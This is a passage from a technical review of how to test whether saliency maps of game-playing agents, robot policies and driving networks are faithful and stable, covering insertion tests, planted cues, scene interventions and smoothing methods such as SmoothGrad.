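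Huber and colleagues used only insertion, because deletion resembles the way masking methods compute their maps. They revealed 84 of a frame's 7,056 pixels at each step. They hid the frame with either black or random noise, and measured either of two outputs. One was the chosen action's value divided by its value on the intact frame, which mostly reflects how good the state is. The other was an estimate of the advantage, namely the chosen action's value minus the average over all actions, which reflects the choice between actions. Huber and colleagues give these mean scores for Ms. Pac-Man:

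| Method | Value, black | Value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Greydanus blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME (one of three variants) | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

No method does well in every column, even though the researchers compared 4,918 parameter settings, looking for ones that worked for all four measures. SARFA has the best advantage score with black and the worst with noise. Its deficit of 0.52 against the random map is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about ten times the standard error if the 1,000 states are independent.

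The fill is a much more likely explanation. In these runs, SARFA and occlusion computed their maps with black patches. When SARFA used blur instead, its advantage score in the test with noise rose from −0.74 to 1.12. When occlusion used grey patches, its value score in the same test rose from 0.54 to 2.98, perhaps because uniform noise averages out to medium grey. With these new fills, both methods fell to about the level of a random map when the test used black. A high insertion score may therefore mean mainly that the map and the test used similar fills.

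In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps had the highest average for advantage with noise, at 0.40 against 0.38 for the best method in Frostbite and 0.89 against 0.87 in Space Invaders. These differences are far too small to matter, since single states varied with standard deviations of 1.2 and 4.2. Still, none of the methods, at its original settings, was measurably better than random by this metric in either game.

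If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, occlusion's value score of 3.08 means that the agent valued the partly hidden frames about three times as highly as the complete ones. This is not necessarily a malfunction. A ghost lowers the value of a state, so occlusion gives it a negative score and the test reveals it late. Until then, the frames show a maze without ghosts. The Greydanus score squares the change in output, so it can't distinguish a ghost from something good, and the test reveals both early. That may account for part of the Greydanus method's low score. But an auditor who asks only which objects matter doesn't need to know whether a ghost raises or lowers the value.

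Random selection can also beat an explanation method in deletion tests. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, call this "random dominance". They tested a network that detects security flaws in program code. Deleting the 20% of words that plain gradients ranked highest lowered the network's score by 72%, and integrated gradients gave a similar drop. Deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. The likely reason is missingness bias, since code with words missing at random is unlike anything in the training data. In images, deleting scattered random pixels damages edges everywhere, while deleting a compact patch leaves the rest of the picture intact. A random control for a robot's map should therefore delete patches similar in size and shape to the regions the map highlights.

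An insertion test can give a top score to a map that jumps from one cue to another. In the two-pixel network f = max(10x₁, 10x₂), with the image (0.501, 0.499), revealing the first pixel first brings the output to its full value of 5.01, while revealing the second first brings it to 4.99, or 99.6% of that value. Two maps that disagree completely therefore get almost the same high score. Both maps fail a deletion test, just as they failed the masking step of the diagnosis, so neither test detects the jump.

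If the policy instead uses only the cup but the map shifts to the bottle, the insertion score drops on that frame. The drop may not show in an average over 1,000 states, so an engineer has to compare the scores of the two matched frames to detect it.

### Removing inputs from a whole run

The tests described so far measure the policy's immediate output, but a tiny error in one movement can ruin the rest of a robot's task. *IMPACT-VLA* therefore restarts the task from the same initial state with some of the inputs replaced, lets the robot act on whatever its cameras then show, and records whether it succeeds.

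The experiment used OpenVLA-OFT on 30 simulated tasks. It divided each task into three to six phases and scored four inputs in each phase: the external camera, the wrist camera, the robot's joint readings and the written instruction. A missing camera image became an average image, and a missing instruction became an empty text. If V(S) is the success rate with only the inputs in S intact, and Pₗ is the set of inputs that come before b in the random order l, the score of input b is

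φ(b) = (1/L) Σₗ [V(Pₗ ∪ {b}) − V(Pₗ)]

Each input's score is a Shapley value estimated from 128 random orders of the inputs. With N inputs, each order takes N + 1 runs. A task with five phases has 20 inputs to score, so it needs 128 × 21 = 2,688 complete runs. That is feasible in simulation but hardly on a real robot.

*IMPACT-VLA* then removed the one to five highest-ranked inputs and measured how much success dropped. The summary score was 0.810 for its own ranking, 0.670 for a ranking by the change in the immediate action, and 0.278 for a random ranking. A task-by-task comparison confirmed its lead over the immediate-action ranking. An insertion test, which kept only the top-ranked inputs, gave 0.104 against 0.030. Both scores are low because a robot with so few inputs rarely succeeds.

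The comparison favours *IMPACT-VLA* because its ranking and the test both count successes after the same kind of replacement. A simpler ranking, based on how much success drops when one input at a time is missing, has the same advantage and scored 0.780 on deletion. Most of the gain over the immediate-action ranking therefore seems to come from measuring success rather than from the elaborate averaging. On insertion, however, the simpler ranking scored only 0.017.

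The choice of replacement mattered less here than in the Atari study. Rankings made with average images, grey, blur and noise had pairwise rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.82. Replacing a whole camera image for an entire phase is a much coarser change than hiding a few pixels, so this result doesn't contradict Huber and colleagues.

Later inputs can also make up for missing earlier ones. In pairs of inputs chosen because they looked redundant, having the later input raised the success rate by 2.5 percentage points on average, but by 8.2 points when the earlier one was missing. Choosing the pairs this way may exaggerate the difference.

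*IMPACT-VLA* would not detect a flickering saliency map, because it scores whole inputs over whole phases rather than single frames or regions, but an adapted version could. Suppose the robot relies on the cup throughout, while the map highlights the cup and the bottle in alternate frames. If an engineer masks the object that the map highlights most brightly in each frame, the cup stays visible half the time, which may be enough for the robot to finish. Masking the cup in every frame would make the robot fail. The difference between the two results would show that the map does not reflect what the robot relies on, but to find it, the engineer must already know to mask the cup.

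### Planting a cue

Researchers can test a saliency map by training a policy to rely on a feature they chose in advance, then checking whether the map highlights it. Greydanus and colleagues added hint pixels to the top of each Atari frame, one for each action, and lit the one for the action that a strong agent would have chosen. They trained some agents to imitate the strong agent with these hints and trained control agents with random values in the same place. Both kinds scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. In all three games tested, the saliency maps differed clearly and showed the agents with useful hints attending to the hint pixels.

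They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 48.4% chose the hint-reliant agent and 35.5% chose the control agent. With maps, 25.8% chose the hint-reliant agent and 58.1% chose the control agent. The share who could not tell stayed at 16.1%.

The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18, which is encouraging, but 13 still didn't. Everyone saw the videos without maps first, so some may have improved because they watched a second time. A group that watched twice without maps would have shown how many. The fault was also unusually easy to see, because the hints were bright, always in the same place and away from the game's objects.

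Participants also answered a second question, about what each agent mainly used. With maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels for the hint-reliant agent. Some of the others named the ball, because the map highlighted both the ball and the hints in some frames. The planted cue comes close to a test of stability here, because if the agent used only the hints, the highlight on the ball was a map error. But the agent may also have used the ball in those frames, and the survey can't distinguish these two possibilities.

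He and colleagues plant a cue gradually. They take a trained network and continue its training on images that carry a small trigger, such as a patch in one corner, together with a wrong label. At regular intervals they save a copy of the network and record two things: the probability P of the wrong label when the trigger is present, and the share C of the trigger that lies among the map's top 10% of pixels. Their measure of faithfulness is the correlation

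cov(P, C) / (σ_P σ_C)

where σ is the standard deviation over the saved copies. In one example, plain gradients reached 0.979 and LIME 0.607. The images stay close to what the network sees in training, which avoids much of the trouble with holes.

A map could score well on this measure and still be almost useless. If P rises from 20% to 40% to 60% while C rises from 1% to 2% to 3%, the correlation is exactly 1, although the map misses nearly all of the trigger. An unstable map would probably score lower, because jumps between saved copies weaken the correlation. However, the test uses the same image each time, so it does not directly measure flicker between frames.

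### Faults of different kinds

A method that exposes one kind of fault may miss another. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted several kinds of fault in image classifiers, in addition to the scrambled weights. For one, they trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs using pictures that put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of background-only pictures correctly, which confirmed that it had learned the spurious cue.

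The maps did highlight the background. An ideal map would be bright on the background and dark on the animal. The structural similarity to this ideal was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the 15 methods, and below 0.08 for the other two. The study also compared each map with a second target, the ideal map weighted by the same method's map of the background without the animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on this comparison, but it partly measures whether a method's own maps are consistent with each other. VarGrad had the highest score, 0.98, even though it was one of the two methods that scored below 0.08 against the ideal map.

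The researchers also flipped 10% of the training labels and compared each affected picture's map with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so an engineer could hardly have found the mislabelled pictures by looking at the maps.

A map can look sensible even when the network was never trained on that type of image. For pictures of clothing, integrated gradients maps from a network trained on clothing and one trained on ordinary photographs had a structural similarity of 0.67, but a rank correlation of about zero. Presumably the outline of a shirt appears in both maps because it is in the picture. An examiner who relies on how a map looks could approve the wrong network.

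In a user study, 54 people played the role of quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the product. These were the median ratings:

| Condition | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Reliance on background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
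| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants were most decisive about the networks whose predictions were visibly wrong. Most said they had relied on the predictions, even though they were also shown maps. With the background fault, most noticed that the map didn't highlight the area they expected, yet some still recommended the network. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people know dogs well and might rely more on maps in an unfamiliar task. An auditor watching a robot has a harder job, because the auditor may see no wrong prediction until the robot fails.

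### Cues that nobody suspects

The researchers who ran the experiments with hint pixels and backgrounds knew where to look, but an auditor usually doesn't. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three kinds of cue in X-rays and dog pictures: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each cue always appeared with one class.

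They first measured how strongly a network relied on its cue, which doesn't require a saliency map. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue, and calculated the percentage of predictions that switched to that class. They called a network spurious if this score was above 85%, and normal if it was below 10% for all cues. For a robot, an engineer could edit a suspicious sticker into recorded frames and count how often the planned movement changes to the one that went with the sticker in training. The engineer could also place a real sticker in the scene.

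A map can help when the examiner knows about the tag. For X-rays of hands, the similarity between a spurious network's maps and an ideal map of the tag alone was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. For normal networks, which ignored the tag, it was still between 0.46 and 0.61. With plain gradients on the dog pictures, the normal network's maps were closer to the ideal map than the spurious network's maps were, at 0.76 against 0.71. A bright spot on a tag is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight.

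To imitate an examiner who does not know about the cue, the researchers compared spurious and normal networks on images without it. If the two networks' maps look the same, the examiner cannot detect the problem from them. On the hand X-rays, guided backpropagation gave a similarity of 0.75. The other three methods gave 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the study's own rule of thumb, so their maps did differ between the two networks. This difference would not help much in practice, because the examiner has only one network, and the maps of two normal networks from separate training runs may differ just as much.

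A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, supports the pessimistic reading. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Participants again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the network. For spurious networks, the median in both groups was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people a little more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the network. The median fell to 2 only among informed participants who used TCAV, a method that measures a network's sensitivity to a concept chosen in advance.

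Unstable maps may make the uninformed examiner's task even harder. If a robot's saliency map highlights a sticker in only three frames out of a hundred, the highlight could be the only visible sign of a spurious cue or one of many false alarms. The examiner could find out which by adding and removing the sticker in those frames, but would first have to pick it out from everything else the map briefly highlights.

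### A planted cue as a test of stability

Planted cues could test stability directly, because the engineer knows which pixels the map should keep highlighting. For example, an engineer could start with an agent trained with hint pixels and a recorded frame in which the hint for "left" is lit. The engineer makes ten copies of the frame, varying the brightness of the playing field slightly and leaving the hints unchanged. In each copy, the engineer then lights the hint for "right" instead and checks that the action changes from left to right. Hiding the ball should not affect the action. If it does, the agent may be using the ball as a second cue.

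If all ten copies pass these checks, the agent relied on the hint every time, and a faithful map of the action should highlight the hint in every copy. Suppose the hint pixels hold 80% of the map's total score in six copies and 10% in the other four. The average is 52%, the same as if they held 52% in every copy. Only the results for each copy show that the explanation method failed in four of them.

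Even if a saliency method performs perfectly on an agent that copies a bright hint, its maps might still be unstable for a driving policy that weighs two lane markings, a kerb and the car in front, because copying a hint is an unusually simple rule. The planted cues should therefore resemble those the real policy is likely to use.

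## Testing conclusions drawn from maps by changing the scene

People who study a policy without a planted cue usually see a bright spot on the map and conclude, for example, that the agent is aiming at a gap in a wall. That conclusion is about objects and plans, but the map contains only scores for pixels. An engineer can test the conclusion with a scene intervention. The engineer changes the state of the environment, for instance by moving an object in a simulator, then renders the image again and checks whether the map and the agent's behaviour change as they should if the conclusion is right.

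### Claims without experiments

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen surveyed how researchers use the saliency maps of game-playing agents. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers took bright regions to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

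Two of those three experiments altered the game scene. In Ms. Pac-Man, researchers placed an extra pellet beside a route that the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without collecting it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the formation. To test the third claim, that a submarine agent had not learned to surface for oxygen, researchers watched more games and found that suffocation was the main cause of death.

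Other claims are impossible to test as they stand. One was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that it hadn't. A claim that the agent fires at divers as often as at enemies would be testable. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed pattern for such claims:

{concept} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

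For the robot in the earlier examples, the hypothesis could be that the bottle is salient, so the policy has learned to locate the cup by the bottle, and it will therefore reach to the left of the bottle wherever the bottle stands. An engineer can test this by moving the bottle, leaving the cup in place and seeing where the gripper goes. The arrow stands for a guess rather than a logical step, and each of the three parts can be wrong on its own.

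### Three kinds of change

Not every change to an image tests such a claim. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- A distortion changes pixels but not the state of the game. The blurs and grey patches of masking methods are distortions, and so is added noise.
- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state but keeps the concept under test, as when a mirror image of the Breakout wall still contains a tunnel.
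- A fat-hand intervention changes the state and, unintentionally, something else that matters. If an engineer moves a cup to test whether a robot recognises it, but puts it out of the arm's reach, a different movement proves little.

The same change can be of the second kind for one concept and the third kind for another. For example, sliding the Breakout wall sideways preserves the concept "a tunnel" but not "a tunnel above the paddle".

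For their own tests, Atrey and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard algorithm, and computed three types of map: gradient maps, the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and object maps, made by painting over one object at a time with the background colour. They used games from Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019, *Toybox*). A researcher can pause a Toybox game, edit its state and resume.

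### The tunnel in Breakout

The evidence for the "tunneling mode" described earlier is a bright spot at the tunnel on the saliency map. Stated in the proposed pattern, the claim is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore steers the ball there. If so, a tunnel elsewhere should also be bright on the map.

The tunnel became dimmer on the saliency map when Atrey and colleagues slid the wall to the left, and brighter when they slid it to the right. The paddle was on the right, so the tunnel's distance from it could have explained the change. To test this, they moved the ball and the paddle to the far left, and in another test they mirrored the whole scene. The original pattern did not return in either test. They conclude that the tunnel's brightness depends heavily on its location.

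This conclusion assumes that an agent that has learned about tunnels treats a moved tunnel like the original, but a trained network may not. Suppose a tunnel in column 14 raises the logit for moving right by 3, while the same tunnel in column 5 raises it by only 0.2. A faithful map must then dim when the tunnel moves to column 5. The dimming refutes the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but the map is correct.

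Alternatively, the agent may aim at the moved tunnel just as before, and the map fails to show it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. An engineer could fill the tunnel with bricks, first in its original position and then in its new one, and compare how much the paddle's movement changes in each case. If the scene is mirrored, the earlier frames need mirroring too, or the ball will seem to have jumped across the screen.

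Tosch and colleagues did measure behaviour, though with an agent trained by a different algorithm, PPO. For each brick in the wall, they emptied the rest of its column, so that one hit would complete a tunnel, and counted the steps until the agent removed the brick. The agent cleared bricks in one central column very quickly, and those in the column to its left and some at the upper left somewhat more slowly. The other bricks all took about equally long. The agent hit the ball to predictable places whatever the wall looked like.

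An agent like this depends on location, so its map should change when the tunnel moves. If the A2C agent also depended on location, its changing maps were accurate, and the mistake was to infer a general strategy from them.

### The score in Amidar

An unstable map at least attracts attention. In the second case study the map stayed much the same while the behaviour changed.

Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player walks along the passages of a board and avoids enemies. The displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. Because the game is deterministic, the agent could have learned to use the score as a guide to its position on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways and recorded the reward and the saliency of the score over 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 samples. They then correlated the two differences from normal play, in reward and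 in saliency. For the object maps, they found:

| Change to the displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.119 |

The agent's performance fell by varying amounts, mostly because it died early, yet the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in normal play. The main text describes all but one of the correlations as insignificant, but the appendix shows that three of the four are significant. This discrepancy matters little because even a correlation of 0.274 leaves more than 92% of the variation unexplained. Part of the correlation may also be an artifact, because after an early death the researchers carried the last reward forward and set the saliency to zero, which by itself can make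 the differences in reward and saliency move together.

If the agent does use the score, the map should stay steady. Hiding the number affects the agent whether the number is right or wrong, so the score stays bright on the map. A wrong number still leads to a wrong turn, however, so an auditor who took the steady map as a sign of steady behaviour would have missed the early deaths.

The experiment also supports part of the original claim, because the agent did worse when only the displayed number was false. But a score of zero on a half-finished board never occurs in normal play, so the agent may have done worse just because the image was unfamiliar. A better test would display the score the agent normally has at a later junction. If the agent uses the score as a guide, it should make the turn it normally makes at that later junction.

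### Enemies in Amidar

In the third case study, Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies were brighter when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. They compared distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies closer or further away. A negative correlation means that closer enemies were brighter:

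| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The value of −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which is what its p-value of 0.35 implies for 1,000 frames. With that correction, the object maps show a clear link of the expected kind for only one enemy in ordinary play, and for none when the researchers moved the enemies.

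Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for the blur maps either, but their own figures show one in ordinary play. All five enemies were brighter when they were closer, a pattern very unlikely to be due to chance. The link almost vanished when the researchers moved the enemies. The impression that closer enemies were brighter on these maps was therefore correct, and only the intervention showed that distance was not the cause. The gradient maps add no evidence, because every value for the moved enemies is exactly zero, including the p-values, which suggests that the calculation failed.

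A likely explanation is that the agent repeats its own route. Enemies in the original game appear to follow fixed loops, so the agent meets them at the same places each time. Their distance is then correlated with place and time, and the policy may respond to those. Tosch and colleagues tested an A2C agent with enemies that started close to the player. It survived surprisingly well by using its jump button. Without the jump, it died quickly under every movement rule except the fixed loops from training. Tosch and colleagues suggest that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies. Such an agent would respond little to an enemy in a new place, so a map that stays dim there could be correct.

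### The right objects, used in the wrong way

A map can also mark all the objects a person would expect and still lead to a false conclusion. Delfosse and colleagues found that Pong agents trained with PPO had learned to read the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which the computer moves up or down to follow the ball. The agents' maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents appeared to be following the game, but their scores fell when the researchers hid the opponent or altered its behaviour. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) recount this finding in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*.

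Blüml and colleagues created more than 224 such changes for 33 Atari games by overwriting values in the games' memory. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball flies towards the agent. The ball is still visible and moves as before, so an agent that tracked the ball should play equally well.

The researchers focused on changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same, because a lower score in a harder game would prove little. About 130 people tried 15 of the changed games after practising the originals, and their scores rose in 13. The most robust pixel-based agents, trained with an algorithm called IMPALA, lost more than half of their score in 10 of the 15.

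A lower score shows that the agent depended on something that changed, but it doesn't show what that was. One version of the road-crossing game Freeway stops all the cars, and an agent may fail there because it has never seen a stationary car. The Pong test is more specific because it changes one suspected cue and leaves the ball unchanged.

### Shifting what the map highlights

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) tests PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that turns a single image of the road into a steering command. Its explanation method averages the activations in each convolutional layer. Starting at the top layer, it enlarges the average, multiplies it by that of the layer below, and repeats this down to the image. The calculation uses neither the steering command nor the three final layers that produce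 it. The map therefore shows where the network detects strong features, but a separate test is needed to measure whether those features affect the steering.

Bojarski and colleagues selected the regions of each image where the map exceeded a threshold and extended them by 30 pixels. They then shifted these regions, the rest of the image, or the whole image sideways, and recorded the median change in steering over 200 images. Shifting the selected regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

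This is good evidence that the selected regions contain most of what PilotNet uses to steer. It is weaker evidence that the exact bright spots matter, because extending a single bright pixel by 30 pixels in each direction produces a region about 61 pixels wide. The study has no control with randomly placed regions of the same size.

The shift test could help with unstable maps because it leaves the object visible and the direction of the expected response is known. Suppose a map highlights the left lane marking in one frame and the right one in a slightly darker copy. An engineer shifts the left marking by 10 pixels in both frames. If the steering changes by 0.8 degrees in the first frame and 0.1 in the second, the policy relies less on the left marking in the darker copy, which is consistent with the maps. If it changes by 0.8 degrees in both, the policy still uses the left marking in the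 darker copy and the second map fails to highlight it. Shifting the marking still leaves unnatural edges, which could also affect the steering, so the engineer should shift a strip of plain road as a control.

### Where no simulator exists

Atrey and colleagues note that they could have made their Breakout changes by editing pixels, although with more work. Erasing a car from a photograph is harder than erasing bricks from Breakout, because the editor has to fill in the road behind the car and remove its shadow and reflections in every camera view and every earlier frame that the policy receives.

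Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested three driving models that write down a reason before they plan a path. They erased the object that the model had named in its reason, such as a stopped truck. Five people first rated the results of three editing programs from 1 to 5, and the best program, which also removes shadows and reflections, averaged 4.61. The researchers then discarded flawed edits, such as those where the red glare of a removed vehicle's tail light remained, which left between 104 and 164 objects per model.

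After the edit, the models no longer cited the missing object, but the planned path did not always match the new reason. In one example, the stated plan changed from nudging right to nudging left, while the path barely changed. The models gave written reasons, not saliency maps, but the procedure would work for maps if an engineer erased the highlighted object and, as a control, a similar unhighlighted one. Manalu and colleagues also blanked the cameras completely to obtain a scale for each model. On these driving scenes, blanking moved the path by 2.6 to 3.3 metres on average, so erasing an object that moves it by 0.3 metres has about a tenth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

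An editing program can leave traces all over an image, even where it was not supposed to change anything. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) stresses that a valid test needs edits that stay local and preserve the rest of the scene. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses a control that a robot test could copy: the researchers also passed unedited images through the same image generator, with an instruction to reproduce the scene. If G(I) is such a copy of image I, and G⁻(I) is the version without the bottle, the effect of the bottle on a policy π is

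‖π(G⁻(I)) − π(G(I))‖

Comparing G⁻(I) with the original photograph would add the generator's traces to the effect.

Real trials are the best check on edited images. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited a robot's camera images to imitate twelve changes, such as coloured light, a person near the table or a different table height. They predicted the robot's success rate from how unusual the edited images were in the policy's internal representation, then ran more than 500 trials on the real robot. The predictions for two policies were off by 10 and 19 percentage points on average. With real photographs of the changed scenes, the same predictor was off by 20 and 21 points, although it had only about a fifth as many images. The edits therefore don't seem to have been the main source of error. But this comparison is of success rates under each condition, so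 it does not show that the policy would choose the same action for an edited image as for a real one.

Majumdar and colleagues also found that editing the lighting left the shadows unchanged, and that an added object did not match between the overhead and wrist cameras. For a robot at a workbench, moving the real bottle may be easier, because the shadows and both camera views then change together. The engineer can't put everything else back in exactly the same place, so the test needs repeated trials with the bottle present and absent. If the policy has a memory, it should also be reset before each trial, or the robot may still be responding to where the bottle stood before.

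## Methods that make maps more stable, and what they cost

Repeated trials with a real bottle take time, so engineers often try to make the saliency map more stable first. They can change the explanation method, which leaves the policy unchanged, or retrain the policy so that its maps vary less. Some researchers also offer stability guarantees, but these are narrower than they sound.

### Averaging over noisy copies

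Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the gradient at one pixel while changing a photograph too slightly for anyone to see. The classifier gave the right class throughout, but the gradient fluctuated sharply. They argued that a local average would mean more than the gradient at a single point. Their method adds random noise e to n copies of the image and averages the gradients:

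S(I) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(I + eₖ)

In the two-pixel network f = max(10x₁, 10x₂), the gradient map jumped from (10, 0) at the image (0.501, 0.499) to (0, 10) at (0.499, 0.501). If noise of standard deviation 0.1 is added to copies of the first image, the first pixel is larger in 50.6% of them, so the average map is about (5.06, 4.94). For the second image it is about (4.94, 5.06). Averaging therefore raises the cosine similarity of the two images' maps from 0 to more than 0.999.

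Those figures assume unlimited noisy copies. With 50 copies, each score has a typical error of 0.7, so two runs on the same image could give (5.8, 4.2) and (4.4, 5.6). Using the same 50 noise patterns for both images removes most of the random difference between their maps, because only about one pattern in 90 gives the two images different gradients. The noise also has to be large compared with the distance to the kink to make the maps stable. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the maps are (9.21, 0.79) and (0.79, 9.21), which is still close to a complete reversal.

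Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise of 10% to 20% of the brightness range and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, so their experiments show that SmoothGrad maps look tidier but don't show that they are more faithful. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses 5% to 20% noise and about 50 copies.

It is still unclear whether the speckle that SmoothGrad removes is meaningless. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that scattered pixels might be central to a network's decision, and eight years later *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still called this uncertain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes SmoothGrad's attributions as slightly less precise locally than those of the plain gradient.

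### Replacing sharp activations

A cheaper way to smooth the map is to round off the network's kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a softplus while computing the map and leave the deployed network unchanged. For the two-pixel network, the equivalent is a smooth maximum:

f_β = (1/β) log(exp(10βx₁) + exp(10βx₂))

At the image (0.501, 0.499), where the deployed function outputs 5.01, it gives:

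| β | Map | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5.05, 4.95) | 5.69 |
| 10 | (5.50, 4.50) | 5.07 |
| 100 | (8.81, 1.19) | 5.01 |
| No smoothing | (10, 0) | 5.01 |

With β at 1, the map is stable, but it explains a function whose output, 5.69, is inaccurate. With β at 100, the output is almost right, but the map again gives one pixel far more weight. SmoothGrad has the same drawback, though less visibly. It averages the gradients over noisy images, which gives the gradient of the average output over those images (5.56 in the example).

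Dombrowski and colleagues proved that softplus smoothing and SmoothGrad are equivalent for a network with a single layer if the noise has a particular bell-like shape. For deeper networks, they observed only that the maps look alike. They found that a softplus β of around 1 worked well and that lowering β restored the original map of a manipulated image. Both methods were also much harder to fool, even when the attacker knew about the smoothing. Softplus smoothing takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad takes one of each for every noisy copy of the image, typically 10 to 50 copies.

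An engineer who smooths a policy this way should still explain the action the original policy selected, because the smoothed network may select a different one when two actions are nearly tied.

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes building the smoother activations into the network, so that the map is computed from the same function that is deployed. The second derivative of softplus is at most β/4. This bound and the size of the weights together limit how fast the gradient can change.

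### More masks and more frames

For methods that use random masks, using more masks reduces only the variation between repeat runs. Halving that variation in Zhang and colleagues' maps of π0.5 would increase the time per map from 5 seconds to about 21, and the maps would still depend on the fill colour.

Averaging the maps of successive frames takes almost no extra computation if the maps already exist, but it can hide real changes in what the agent relies on. Suppose a robot relies only on the cup in nine frames and only on the bottle in the tenth, and each map is correct. The average gives the bottle 10%, which looks like background noise. If the gripper closed in the tenth frame, the average hides the most important frame. Averaging also makes an abrupt shift in the maps look gradual when the task enters a new phase. Adding up the scores within each object before averaging prevents camera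 movement from blurring the bright spots, but it doesn't solve these other problems.

### When averaging hides a real switch

Averaging over noisy copies of a single frame can also hide a switch. Suppose a car steers by whichever lane marking has the higher contrast, like the two-pixel network. If the contrasts change from (0.501, 0.499) to (0.499, 0.501), the policy switches markings, but the SmoothGrad map gives the two markings nearly equal weight both times. If they change from (0.65, 0.35) to (0.35, 0.65), the map changes from (9.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 9.8), which shows the switch clearly. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore hides the switch when the contrasts differ by much less than 0.1 and shows it when they differ by much more.

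The engineer may want to hide the smaller switch. Either marking is enough there, and a map that shows both is a fair description of what the policy can use under slightly different light, though not of what the steering responds to at that instant. The noise level should therefore match the changes that the engineer considers irrelevant, such as measured camera noise, rather than be chosen to give the cleanest picture.

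Like Baseline Shapley scores, SmoothGrad's average hides how the policy combines its cues. A policy that outputs 5x₁ + 5x₂ has the gradient (5, 5) for every image, which is nearly the same as the SmoothGrad map of the policy that takes the maximum. Across the noisy copies, the first policy's gradient doesn't vary, while each pixel's gradient for the maximum is sometimes 10 and sometimes 0, with a standard deviation of 5. VarGrad maps show this spread. Keeping the individual maps is even better, because the engineer can then see whether half of them highlight only the left marking and half only the right.

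### Does stability cost faithfulness?

A constant map is perfectly stable and useless, so it seems that any gain in stability must cost some faithfulness. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, dispute this. They measure instability as the largest change in the map within a small distance of the image. Their measure of unfaithfulness, called infidelity, is

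E[(d·S(I) − (f(I) − f(I − d)))²]

Here d is a random, substantial change to the image. Infidelity is the average squared difference between d·S(I), the fall in output predicted from the map, and the actual fall.

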